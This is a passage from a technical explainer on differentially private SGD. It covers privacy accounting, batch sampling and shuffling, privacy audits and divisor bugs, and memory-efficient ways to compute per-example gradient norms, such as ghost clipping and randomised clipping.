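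Trial runs to find good settings also add to the total privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues note that a trainer can add up the privacy losses of these runs, although better methods exist when only the best result matters. They also fixed the noise and the number of steps in advance, because choosing them during training based on the privacy loss so far needs a more careful analysis.

### What newer accountants improve

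The moments accountant gives a valid ε but not the smallest one, because Markov's inequality is loose. Current accountants instead track the privacy loss distribution, meaning the full set of possible losses with their probabilities. They divide one step's losses into narrow bins, calculate the distribution of the sum over T steps with a fast Fourier transform, and compute δ from

δ = E[max(0, 1 − exp(ε − loss))].

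A total loss slightly above ε adds almost nothing to this δ, whereas the moments accountant counts it as a complete failure. Narrower bins bring the result as close to the exact value as needed. In the example with σ = 4, the sum of 10,000 small losses is nearly normal, so the exact ε can be estimated by hand. It is about 0.95, compared with 1.26 from the moments accountant. A trainer who accepts an ε of 1.26 could lower σ to about 3.1.

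These accountants still need care because adding a record and removing one can give different values of δ, and some software checks only the direction that is worse for a single step. Lebeda and colleagues showed, using Laplace noise, that the other direction can become worse after two steps. They searched for a similar case with Gaussian noise, found none, and conjecture that none exists. Calculating δ in both directions and taking the larger value avoids relying on that conjecture.

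### Poisson sampling and shuffling

All of these totals are for Poisson sampling, which chooses each example for each batch independently. Most training software instead shuffles the data and splits it into batches of equal size, so that each example appears exactly once per pass, or epoch. Abadi and colleagues also shuffled, and assumed independent choices only to simplify the analysis. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) note in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* that leading implementations often shuffle but report the guarantee for Poisson sampling.

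*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proved that the difference, long treated as a technicality, can be substantial for a single epoch. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to several epochs.

Their argument uses an extreme dataset in which Alice's example has a clipped gradient of +1 and every other example has −1. With batches of exactly b examples, every batch without her record sums to −b, and the batch with her record sums to −b + 2. If a blank record with zero gradient replaces hers, that batch sums to −b + 1. Each epoch therefore has one unusual batch, and an observer only needs to judge which of these two values better fits the highest noisy sum. If the software keeps the same order in every epoch, the unusual batch is always in the same position, so the observer can also average its noisy sums across epochs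 to reduce the noise.

A run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ illustrates the size of the gap.

| How the software forms batches | ε |
|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | 0.96 |
| A new random batch of fixed size at each step | 15.26 |
| One shuffle, same order in all ten epochs | at least about 25 |

The first two values are from Lebeda and colleagues, and the third comes from applying Chua and colleagues' formula to the same settings. The factor e^ε is 2.6 for the first row and about 4 million for the second.

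The second row is so much worse because, in a batch of fixed size, Alice's record replaces another one. This can change the sum by 2C instead of C, so a trainer needs twice the noise for the same guarantee. In effect, the run has the privacy of Poisson sampling with σ = 0.4, where amplification mostly fails. At σ = 4 and q = 0.01, the same mismatch would only about double ε. The mismatch is therefore most dangerous for people who chose a σ near or below 1 because their accountant computed a small ε.

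Reshuffling before every epoch also gives a weaker guarantee than Poisson sampling over a wide range of settings, though Chua and colleagues found that shuffling does slightly better when ε is large. Their results for shuffling are lower bounds on the privacy loss, so the actual loss may be higher. They describe finding a tight upper bound as an open problem, and found that existing upper bounds were often no better than assuming no shuffling.

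Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, but much training software runs efficiently only when the size is constant. Chua and colleagues solve this with truncated Poisson sampling, in which the trainer sets a maximum batch size B somewhat above the expected size. The software randomly drops examples from any larger batch until B are left, and fills any smaller batch up to B with dummy examples of zero weight.

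The truncation increases δ by at most T·(1 + e^ε) times the probability that a batch exceeds B. With an expected batch size of 4,096, B = 4,608, ε = 1 and T = 10,000 steps, the increase is below 10⁻⁹.

To test the effect on accuracy, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict ad clicks on about 46 million examples. At the same σ, truncated Poisson sampling and shuffling produced similar models. When each method used the noise its own analysis required, Poisson sampling did better at low ε, even though the noise for shuffling was an optimistic estimate. Without any noise, shuffling did better, perhaps because Poisson sampling leaves out about 37% of the examples in a single epoch.

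### A proposed limit on privacy and accuracy

In January 2026, Ertan and van Dijk published *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, which argues that DP-SGD cannot combine strong privacy with high accuracy against a worst-case attacker. Their theorem covers one epoch of shuffled training with M steps. It states that at least one of the following must hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)  or  κ ≥ (1/√8)·(1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

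Here κ measures how far an attacker's error rates can get from those of random guessing. It is 0 for perfect privacy and can't exceed 0.71. For M = 390, the second condition means that an attacker who starts at even odds can guess correctly about 72% of the time.

The attacker sees the noisy update of every step and knows the size of each batch and the sum of everyone else's clipped gradients. Subtracting the others' contribution from each update leaves M numbers. Without Alice's record, all are pure noise; with it, one is higher by 1 (in units of C). The attacker checks whether the largest number is above a threshold. The largest of M noise draws is typically about σ·√(2 ln M), so Alice's contribution tends to stand out if σ is below 1/√(2 ln M). A similar limit holds for Poisson sampling, with κ multiplied by about 0.63 because her record may never enter a batch.

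The standard definition of differential privacy requires protection even against an attacker this strong. Chua and colleagues cite a proof by Annamalai that, without further assumptions about the loss function, hiding the intermediate updates and publishing only the final model cannot improve the general guarantee.

The theorem is sound, but the noise level it requires is low. The threshold for σ is 0.29 for 390 steps, 0.24 for 5,000 and 0.17 for 23 million. Ertan and van Dijk calculate that training on CIFAR-10 with σ at the threshold and batches of 128 gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and 103.7 after ten. Few people would call a run with either ε private. The theorem gives a minimum noise level that any private run has to exceed, but it doesn't show what accuracy is possible above that level.

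The case against high accuracy therefore rests on Ertan and van Dijk's experiments. Noise at the threshold cut a standard image network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.1% to 40.4% after ten epochs with batches of 128, but only from 70.5% to 59.8% with batches of 512. They chose most of the training settings for training without noise, and say that they were not aiming for the best possible accuracy. De and colleagues reached 81.4% on the same dataset at ε = 8, which takes considerably more noise than the threshold. That is close to the 82.2% that Ertan and van Dijk's network reached in 25 epochs without noise. Ertan and van Dijk write that their result doesn't make private learning infeasible and that the limit comes from the definition of the attacker. Their experiments do show that adding noise to an ordinary training recipe with small batches can greatly reduce accuracy.

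### A corrected analysis of the per-step guarantee

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) identifies a different problem. The usual analysis covers the noisy sum of clipped gradients, but DP-SGD then divides this sum by a batch size. If the batch size used depends on the private data, the division is not post-processing, and the guarantee for the sum may not hold for the result.

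Dividing by the actual batch size has this problem, and Wang and colleagues show that dividing by the expected size can have it too. If software calculates the expected size as N·q, adding one record changes the divisor to (N + 1)·q, which multiplies the noise in every coordinate by N/(N + 1). An observer who can subtract the gradients can measure the size of the noise, and the measurement is more precise when the model has more parameters.

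When a dataset grows from four examples to five, the noise shrinks by 20%. In a model with 26,010 parameters, the observer can estimate the size of the noise to within about 0.4% from one update, and so can tell which dataset the trainer used almost regardless of σ. With 60,000 examples and 1.5 million parameters, adding one record changes the noise by only 0.0017%, while the error of the estimate is about 0.06%. The observer then learns little from a single step, but over 10,000 steps the error falls to about 0.0006%, which is smaller than the change, so a large dataset doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

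Wang and colleagues tested four published DP-SGD methods, three of which use Meta's Opacus library. All four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. The tests covered a single step on datasets of four and five examples, with a high noise multiplier of 10 that made the claimed guarantee very strong. Wang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is exact only when every example is in every batch (q = 1). For smaller q, a guarantee weaker than the standard one indicates only a possible violation.

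The attack also requires the dataset's size to be secret and to affect the divisor. Lebeda and colleagues, like earlier researchers, treat the dataset size and the expected batch size as public. If the trainer fixes q and the divisor in advance and would use the same numbers for either dataset, the division is post-processing again, and Wang and colleagues confirm that the standard guarantee holds. Their result therefore identifies an easily fixed error in how some software and papers implement or describe DP-SGD.

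Recent versions of Opacus round N·q down to a whole number, so the divisor is the same for most pairs of neighbouring datasets but differs for some. An earlier bug report suggested that this causes no significant loss of privacy for large datasets. Wang and colleagues disagree, because their analysis gives a much weaker guarantee for the pairs where the divisor differs.

### Testing a claimed ε by attack

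An audit tests a privacy claim by experiment. The auditor picks two neighbouring datasets, trains many models on each, and uses an attack to guess which dataset each model came from. The attack has a false positive rate (how often it says that the extra example was present when it wasn't) and a false negative rate (how often it misses the example). If training is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then

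1 − false negative rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

An attack that does better than this refutes the claim. Suppose an attack's false positive rate is at most 5% and its false negative rate is at most 40%, after allowing for statistical error. Ignoring δ, ε must then be at least ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5. The number of trials limits how much an audit can show. Even if an attack makes no false positives in 10,000 trials, the true rate could be about 0.03%, so the audit can't establish an ε much above 8.

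The best-known audit to find a bug is *Debugging Differential Privacy* by Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022). They examined an open-source implementation of a DP-SGD variant whose developers claimed ε = 0.21 on MNIST. After training many thousands of models with and without one chosen example, they found that ε had to be at least 2.79. The claimed ε allowed adding or removing one example to make any outcome at most 1.23 times as likely, but the measured factor was at least 16. The code had mishandled the batch size when calculating the sensitivity, so it added too little noise.

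A bug was discovered more recently in Opacus. Wang and colleagues report that an audit by Cebere and colleagues (2026) measured an ε of about 2.5 on small datasets where the library's accountant gave about 1.2. The rounded divisor caused this gap, which the audit did not find on large datasets.

Training thousands of models is impractical for large networks. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a method that needs only one run. The auditor prepares many test examples and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, then uses an attack to guess the result of every toss. Ignoring δ, if training is private with parameter ε, at most a fraction e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the guesses can be correct on average, which is 73% at ε = 1. If 800 out of 1,000 guesses are correct, ε is at least about 1.25 with 95% confidence.

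An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't prove one, because differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible attack, and an audit tries only a few of each. A low result may mean that the training is private, the attack was weak, or the chosen example was easy to hide. The audit may also leave out the faulty part of the procedure. According to Wang and colleagues, several earlier audits of DP-SGD, including the one-run audit by Steinke and colleagues, found no violation, but they tested the noisy sum without the division that follows it.

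## Computing each example's gradient norm without running out of memory

Clipping each example's gradient requires its norm (its length). The direct method is to compute all the per-example gradients, hold them in memory and measure each one. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes 4 GB in the usual 32-bit format, so the gradients for 20 examples alone would use all the memory on an 80 GB graphics processor (GPU).

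Most of the methods below give exactly the same clipped sum as this direct calculation and differ only in how much time and memory they use. Per-layer clipping and randomised clipping save more by changing how gradients are clipped.

### One example at a time

Take a linear layer with d inputs and p outputs, whose weights form a matrix of p·d numbers. For a physical batch of B examples, the activations form a matrix A with B rows of length d, and the output gradients form a matrix G with B rows of length p. The gradient for the weights is

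GᵀA = g₁a₁ᵀ + g₂a₂ᵀ + … + g_B·a_Bᵀ.

Each term is one example's gradient, but ordinary training keeps only their sum.

The simplest solution is to run backpropagation on one example at a time, clip the result and add it to a running total. This needs little memory and, in principle, no more arithmetic than ordinary training. But it is slow, because a GPU gets its speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once, and a batch of one leaves most of the chip idle. Each example may also need its own transfer to the GPU. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (Lee and Kifer, 2020) describes TensorFlow Privacy as working this way. With batches of 128, the paper's own method ran 54 to 94 times as fast as a simple loop. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) mentions a variant that runs many copies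 of the model in parallel, each on one example.

### Building all the gradients at once

Ordinary training already puts everything needed for the separate gradients on the GPU. The Opacus library collects it with hooks, which are small functions that PyTorch runs whenever data pass through a layer. One hook saves the layer's activations on the forward pass, and another captures its output gradients on the backward pass. Opacus then multiplies each example's output gradient by its activation in a single batched operation, without adding up the results. This produces one matrix of p·d numbers for each of the B examples.

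The JAX library gets the same result with a tool called vmap. The programmer writes a function that computes the gradient for one example, and vmap turns it into a function that computes the gradients for every example in the batch at once.

Both approaches need only one backward pass, but they store B gradients for every layer. In an example from PyTorch's *Enabling Fast Gradient Clipping and Ghost Clipping in Opacus*, the backward pass for 32 examples through a small network of 15.6 million parameters increased memory use by about 3.7 GB, compared with 63 MB in ordinary training. Language models have an additional problem because their embedding layer (the table that turns tokens into vectors) is very large. In GPT-2 it has about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers, so its gradients for ten examples take up about 1.5 GB.

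### The norm of an outer product

Clipping requires only the norm of each example's gradient and the sum of the clipped gradients, not the individual gradients. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, showed how to get the norms with little extra computation. He intended the method for importance sampling, which picks examples with larger gradient norms more often, and didn't mention privacy.

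Suppose a layer has two inputs and three outputs, and one example has the activation a = (1, 2) and the output gradient g = (3, 0, 4). Its gradient is the outer product gaᵀ, which contains every entry of g times every entry of a:

| | a₁ = 1 | a₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ = 3 | 3 | 6 |
| g₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g₃ = 4 | 4 | 8 |

The squared norm is 9 + 36 + 16 + 64 = 125, which equals the squared length of a times the squared length of g, 5 × 25. The two are always equal because the sum of gᵢ²aⱼ² over all i and j factors into (Σgᵢ²)(Σaⱼ²). The norm of the gradient is therefore |a||g|, here about 11.2. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the gradient has 16.8 million entries, but the formula uses only the 10,240 entries of a and g.

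Many layers also have a bias, a constant they add to each output. A bias acts like a weight whose input is always 1, so including it adds 1 to the squared length of a. In the example, the squared norm becomes 6 × 25 = 150. The software then adds the squared norms from all layers and takes the square root to get the norm of the whole gradient.

The output gradients have to come from the sum of the losses, but most training code averages the loss over a batch of B examples, which makes every output gradient B times too small. Unless the software corrects for this, the norms are also B times too small, and many gradients that need clipping won't be clipped.

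### Clipping by reweighting the loss

Once the norms are known, the clipped sum follows from a second, ordinary backward pass. Lee and Kifer named the key quantity νᵢ, the factor by which clipping shortens example i's gradient:

νᵢ = min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where gᵢ is now the example's gradient for the whole model.

They multiply each example's loss by its factor νᵢ and differentiate the total, Σνᵢ·ℓ(θ, xᵢ). The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so this gives Σνᵢgᵢ, the sum of the clipped gradients. In the worked step with four examples and C = 1, the factors were 0.2, 1, 1 and 0.5. Backpropagating 0.2ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + 0.5ℓ₄ gives (0.3, 1.0), as before. The software has to treat the factors as constants, because they also depend on the parameters and differentiating them would add unwanted terms.

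The full method, fast gradient clipping, has five parts:

1. Run the forward pass and keep the B losses separate.
2. Backpropagate the sum of the losses. At each layer, find every example's squared gradient norm.
3. Add the squared norms over the layers, take square roots and compute the factors νᵢ.
4. Backpropagate the weighted sum of the losses.
5. Add noise and update the parameters.

Goodfellow's formula gives the norms in step 2 for a linear layer that is applied once per example. For other kinds of layer, the software builds the layer's B gradients, computes their norms and discards the gradients before moving to the next layer. A recurrent layer, for example, uses the same weights at every time step, so Lee and Kifer compute an outer product for each step and add the products. Memory use depends on the largest layer instead of the whole model, but training needs a second backward pass.

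### Ghost clipping for sequences

Language models apply each linear layer to every token in a sequence, using the same weights. For one example with T tokens, let A and G now have one row per token. The example's gradient is again GᵀA, but the sum now runs over the tokens within the example. Goodfellow's formula gives the norm of each term in this sum, not the norm of the sum.

The difference matters because gradients from different positions can cancel or reinforce each other. Suppose both positions of a two-token example have the activation (1, 2), and their output gradients are (3, 0, 4) and (−3, 0, −4). Each position's gradient has a squared norm of 125, but the two are opposites, so the example's gradient is zero. If both output gradients are instead (3, 0, 4), the example's gradient has a squared norm of 500.

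Adding the squared norms of the positions gives 250 in both cases, which would cause needless clipping in the first case and break the privacy guarantee in the second. In the second case, the software would treat a gradient of length 22.4 as if its length were 15.8, so clipping would shorten it only to 1.41C instead of C. With 4,096 positions that all agree, the clipped gradient could have a length of 64C.

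Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, derived the correct formula. Squaring the sum of the outer products gives one term for every pair of positions s and t:

‖GᵀA‖² = Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · aₜ)(gₛ · gₜ)

The dot products aₛ · aₜ are the entries of the T × T matrix AAᵀ, and the dot products gₛ · gₜ are the entries of GGᵀ. The software computes these two matrices, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. When the two positions cancel, this gives:

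| Pair of positions | Entry of AAᵀ | Entry of GGᵀ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | −25 | −125 |
| 2 and 1 | 5 | −25 | −125 |
| 2 and 2 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

The products add up to zero, as they should. Li and colleagues named the method ghost clipping because it never forms the per-example gradients. The rest of the procedure, including the second backward pass, is the same as in fast gradient clipping.

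The formula also covers embedding layers. Looking up a token in the embedding table is the same as multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. The dot product aₛ · aₜ is therefore 1 if positions s and t hold the same token and 0 otherwise. At GPT-2's maximum length of 1,024 tokens, the two T × T matrices have 2.1 million entries per example, compared with 38 million for the embedding layer's gradient.

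Other model components need their own versions of the calculation. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) adapts the two-pass procedure to tensor-train adapters, small trainable modules that represent a large matrix as a chain of small arrays. Summing the layers' squared norms also relies on each layer having its own weights. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) examines this assumption for models that reuse one matrix in two places.

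### Choosing the cheaper method for each layer

For each example, ghost clipping stores 2T² numbers per layer, while building the gradient requires storing p·d. Ghost clipping therefore needs less memory only when 2T² is below p·d. For the layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the gradient has 16.8 million numbers whatever the length of the text. The ghost matrices have 0.13 million at 256 tokens and 33.6 million at 4,096, so ghost clipping saves memory only for texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens.

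Images reach this limit much sooner. *Scalable & Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Mao and Xu, 2022) extended ghost clipping to convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights over an image. The method copies the patch of the image under each grid position into a row of a matrix. The convolution then becomes a linear layer in which T is the number of positions.

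The first layer of the image network VGG11, applied to pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, has about 50,000 positions but only 1,728 weights. Ghost clipping would store 5 billion numbers per picture for this layer, far more than the 1,728 in the picture's gradient. In the last layers of such networks, the image has shrunk to a few positions and the layers have millions of weights, so ghost clipping takes far less memory than storing each picture's gradient.

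Bu, Mao and Xu therefore check each layer before training and use ghost clipping only where 2T² < p·d (with d counting all the weights that feed one output). This is mixed ghost clipping. The gain can be much larger than the choice between the two pure methods suggests. For one picture in ResNet-18, a common image network, the norm calculation takes the following amounts of memory, added up over all layers:

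| Method | Numbers stored |
|---|---|
| Ghost clipping in every layer | 399 million |
| Per-example gradients in every layer | 11.5 million |
| The cheaper of the two in each layer | 1.0 million |

These figures come from a later paper, *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), by the group that proposed automatic clipping. The switch happens where the image has shrunk to 14 × 14 positions.

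The rule compares memory use, and the limit on T for saving time is lower. Computing the two ghost matrices takes about 2T²(p + d) operations per example, and building the gradient takes 2Tpd. Ghost clipping is therefore faster only when T is below pd/(p + d), or about 1,640 tokens for the layer above. Between 1,640 and 2,900 tokens, it saves memory but needs more operations. Bu, Mao and Xu also wrote a version that chooses the faster method for each layer, but found little difference in practice.

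### Saving the second backward pass

Ghost clipping computes every layer's output gradients twice. The first backward pass uses them to compute the norms, then deletes them. The second pass computes them again, multiplied by the factors νᵢ.

Bu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the output gradients from the first pass, a method they call book-keeping. Once the factors are known, the software multiplies each example's stored output gradients by νᵢ and then multiplies the result by the activations. For each layer, this gives the clipped sum directly:

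Σᵢ νᵢ·GᵢᵀAᵢ

The stored output gradients can be rescaled instead of recomputed because backpropagation is linear. Multiplying an example's loss by νᵢ also multiplies each of its output gradients by νᵢ. In a 2015 report, Goodfellow already suggested rescaling these gradients and repeating only the last step of backpropagation, for layers that are applied once per example.

An ordinary backward pass computes both the output gradients and the unclipped gradient for the weights. DP-SGD doesn't use the unclipped gradient, so book-keeping also saves work by skipping that computation in PyTorch.

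To see how much these changes save, take the forward pass through a linear layer as one unit of work. It needs about 2BTpd operations. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes two more units, one to pass the gradient back to the layer before and one for the weights. The total amount of work for the 2,048 × 8,192 layer is then:

| Method | Backward passes | Work at 256 tokens | Work at 4,096 tokens |
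|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| All per-example gradients at once | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast gradient clipping | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Ghost clipping | 2 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Book-keeping | 1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

The table follows Bu and colleagues' breakdown of each method into operations. Their summary lists fast gradient clipping at the equivalent of 4 units, but the operations they list for it add up to 5. At 256 tokens, book-keeping needs only about 5% more arithmetic than ordinary training, but at 4,096 tokens, the ghost matrices alone take 2.5 units.

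For long inputs, Bu and colleagues combine book-keeping with the layer-by-layer choice. In layers where the ghost matrices would be larger than the gradients, the software computes the per-example gradients, stores them until the clipping factors are known, and then sums them weighted by those factors. This brings the work back to about 3 units at 4,096 tokens, but those layers need memory for B gradients.

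Keeping the output gradients also takes memory, T·p numbers per example for each layer. For the layer described above, that is 2.1 million numbers at 256 tokens, one eighth of the size of a gradient, and 33.6 million at 4,096 tokens, twice the size of a gradient. Book-keeping therefore suits short sequences best. It applies to the weights of linear, embedding and convolutional layers, which Bu and colleagues say hold 99.9% of the parameters in modern networks. It runs somewhat slower in practice than the operation counts predict, and they believe the main cause is overhead from PyTorch's hooks.

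### Clipping each layer separately

Every method so far has to finish a backward pass before it can clip anything, because the factor νᵢ depends on the norm over all layers. Per-layer clipping removes the wait. Each layer k gets its own clipping norm C_k, and the software clips that layer's part of the gradient as soon as backpropagation reaches it. One example can then change the whole sum by at most

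√(C₁² + C₂² + … + C_K²),

which takes the place of C when the software sets the noise. With K layers and C_k = C/√K for each, the limit is C, as in ordinary DP-SGD.

*Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a fast implementation of per-layer clipping, which researchers had tried before. At each layer, the software computes the norms with the ghost formula, then scales and adds the gradients in a single operation. It needs no second pass or stored output gradients, and on GPT-2 it ran within 15% of ordinary training speed. *FlashDP* (2025) also describes a per-layer version of ghost clipping.

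The drawback of per-layer clipping is that it can change the direction of an example's gradient as well as shorten it. Ordinary clipping, which He and colleagues call flat clipping, only shortens it. Suppose a network has two layers, and an example's gradient has length 3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. With C = 1, flat clipping reduces these lengths to 0.99 and 0.16, so the second layer's part is still a sixth as long as the first's. Per-layer clipping, with a limit of 0.71 for each layer, reduces the first length to 0.71 and leaves the second at 0.5, so the second layer's part is now about 70% as long as the first's.

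In He and colleagues' experiments, fixed per-layer limits clearly reduced accuracy, even after careful tuning:

| Task | ε | Fixed per-layer clipping | Flat clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, from scratch | 3 | 60.6% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10 images, from scratch | 8 | 67.8% | 73.9% |
| SST-2 sentences, fine-tuning | 3 | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| SST-2 sentences, fine-tuning | 8 | 89.7% | 91.7% |

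The likely reason is that gradient lengths change unevenly across layers. In training on CIFAR-10, gradients were short in all layers early on and later grew long in the layers near the input, so no fixed set of limits suits both stages.

He and colleagues solved this by applying Andrew and colleagues' adaptive method to each layer separately, so that each C_k follows a chosen quantile of that layer's gradient lengths. The software must then privately estimate K fractions per step instead of one. If these estimates use a share r of the privacy budget, the noise multiplier for the gradients rises from σ to σ/√(1 − r). He and colleagues used shares from 1% to 10%, which raise σ by 0.5% to 5.4%.

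With 50 layers, σ = 1 and r = 1%, the noise added to the count used to compute each fraction has a standard deviation of about 35. That would swamp the count in a batch of 50 examples but matters little in a batch of several thousand.

Adaptive per-layer clipping closed the gap with flat clipping. When He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to turn tables into text, the two methods' BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference text, differed by less than one point, and each method scored higher in two of the four comparisons. Per-layer clipping also takes less time per pass over the data, so it reaches the same quality sooner. The speed advantage is small when a trainer fine-tunes only a few of the model's parameters on a single GPU.

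The trainer also has to decide how to divide the noise among the layers. If two layers have limits of 1 and 0.1, and σ = 1, the simplest option is to add noise with a standard deviation of 1.005 to every coordinate. That is about ten times the second layer's limit. The other option is to scale the noise to each layer's limit, which gives a standard deviation of 1.41 for the first layer and 0.14 for the second. Both options give the same privacy guarantee. He and colleagues used the first in most of their experiments.

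The second option is useful when a model is too large for one GPU. Flat clipping would require the GPUs to exchange norms for every example, which interrupts the schedule that keeps them all busy. He et al. gave each GPU its own clipping limit for the part of the model it holds. Each GPU scales its noise to its own limit, so it doesn't need the other GPUs' limits.

They used this per-device clipping to fine-tune the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to summarise conversations. They trained only LoRA modules, small matrices added to the model's frozen weights. At ε = 1, the summaries scored 41.3 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference text. GPT-3 fine-tuned without privacy scored 45.9, and the much smaller GPT-2 XL without privacy scored 39.4. The method therefore works at this size, but they didn't run GPT-3 with flat clipping, so we can't tell how much per-device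 clipping reduces accuracy.

### Estimating the norms with random projections

For long texts, both ways of finding an exact norm need a lot of memory. One stores a full gradient per example, and the other stores matrices whose size grows with the square of the text's length. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues replace the exact norm with a random estimate in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (May 2026). Their method, DP-SGD-RC, uses an estimator that Hutchinson introduced in 1989.

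The simplest version chooses a random sign, +1 or −1, for each output and adds up the entries of g with these signs. In the earlier example, with a = (1, 2) and g = (3, 0, 4), the sum is 7 or −7 if the first and third signs agree, and 1 or −1 if they differ. Multiplying the square of this sum by the squared length of a, which is 5, gives 5 × 49 = 245 half of the time and 5 × 1 = 5 the other half. The average is 125, the correct squared norm.

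One such estimate is very rough, so DP-SGD-RC averages k of them. It also uses normally distributed random numbers instead of signs. For one example and one layer, it takes three steps:

1. Draw a random matrix P with p rows and k columns, whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1/k.
2. Multiply the output gradients by it to get GP, which has T rows and only k columns.
3. Compute Aᵀ(GP), a matrix of d × k numbers, and add up the squares of its entries.

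Multiplying in this order saves memory because the software never builds the d × p gradient or a T × T matrix. It sums the estimates across layers, then clips with a weighted loss and a second backward pass, as in fast gradient clipping. An earlier method, DP-SGD-JL, also used random projections but needed k + 1 forward passes.

Ullah and colleagues recommend k between 32 and 64. The table below applies their memory formulas to one example of 4,096 tokens and the layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs. It counts only the extra numbers needed to find the norm, not the activations and output gradients that ordinary training also uses.

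| Method | Output gradients kept | Output gradients deleted after use |
|---|---|---|
| Building the gradient | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Ghost clipping | 33.6 million | 16.8 million |
| Random estimate, k = 32 | 0.46 million | 0.39 million |

The second column applies to methods with two backward passes, which can delete a layer's output gradients early. In ghost clipping, the software can compute GGᵀ, delete G and reuse its space for AAᵀ. This raises the length at which ghost clipping stops saving memory from about 2,900 tokens to 4,096. Of the 0.39 million numbers for the random estimate, 0.26 million are in P, which all examples in the batch share.

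The random estimate's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text. For the same layer and two examples at a time, it uses the least memory from about 380 tokens to about 520,000, according to the formulas. For longer texts, building the gradient takes less memory because the gradient's size doesn't depend on length.

In Ullah and colleagues' measurements, the extra memory for this layer fell by 99% compared with fast gradient clipping, and the arithmetic for the norms fell by 98%. Total peak memory fell by only 39%, because the activations and output gradients still have to be stored, though this was somewhat more than the 28% their formulas give. The savings were lower for smaller layers.

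### What a wrong norm costs in privacy

Overestimating an example's gradient norm clips the gradient more than necessary, which is harmless for privacy, but underestimating it can leave the gradient longer than C. With k = 32, the estimates in Ullah and colleagues' simulations were off by about 20% on average. In the worst case, when a gradient is a single outer product, the estimated squared norm is less than half the true value just under 1% of the time, which leaves the clipped gradient longer than 1.41C.

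The sensitivity is therefore random, so the usual privacy analysis doesn't apply. Ullah and colleagues work out how likely an underestimate of each size can be for any possible gradient, and average the privacy loss over that worst-case distribution. They also prove that Rényi differential privacy, the modern form of the moments accountant, gives no finite guarantee here, because an estimate can come arbitrarily close to zero. This is extremely unlikely, but it makes the moments infinite. An accountant that tracks the full privacy loss distribution can count such events towards δ instead.

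The extra risk requires more noise. At ε = 0.7 on BBC, a collection of news articles to sort by topic, the noise multiplier rises from 4.073 for exact clipping to 4.354 for k = 32, an increase of about 7%. The increase depends strongly on k. At ε = 2 on the same task, the results were:

| k | Noise multiplier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.156 | 88.0% |
| 32 | 1.821 | 95.1% |
| 64 | 1.774 | 95.4% |
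| 512 | 1.757 | 95.4% |

To test the method on long texts, Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The other two tasks were summarising bills (BillSum) and answering questions (HotpotQA). At ε = 2 and k = 32, averaged over three runs, the scores were:

| Task | Without privacy | Exact clipping | Randomised clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
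| BBC, accuracy | 95.20% | 94.06% | 95.60% |
| BillSum, ROUGE-1 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.480 |
| HotpotQA, exact answers | 61.06% | 61.35% | 61.31% |

Randomised clipping did about as well as exact clipping, but two of these tasks are a weak test. On HotpotQA, both private methods scored slightly higher than training without privacy, and on BBC, randomised clipping did. If privacy noise barely affects the scores on a task, slightly more noise won't noticeably change them either.

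With stronger privacy (ε = 0.7), accuracy on BBC fell to 67.1% with exact clipping and 64.3% with randomised clipping. The scores varied by 5 to 7 points between runs, so three runs are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

Ullah and colleagues also tried a more accurate estimator, Hutch++, which first finds the directions that contain most of the gradient, measures those exactly and uses random numbers only for the rest. It scored 70.6% in the same test, again within the variation between runs, and took about three times as long to estimate the norms of the largest layer. Its errors are far smaller, but it needed the same noise multiplier of 4.354 because the privacy analysis assumes an attacker who knows part of the calculation. This assumption makes the proof manageable, but it means that a more accurate estimator doesn't reduce the noise required. A tighter analysis could lower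 the noise. DP-SGD-RC still needs two backward passes, and Ullah and colleagues leave combining it with book-keeping to future work.

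## What private training costs in time, memory, batch size and accuracy

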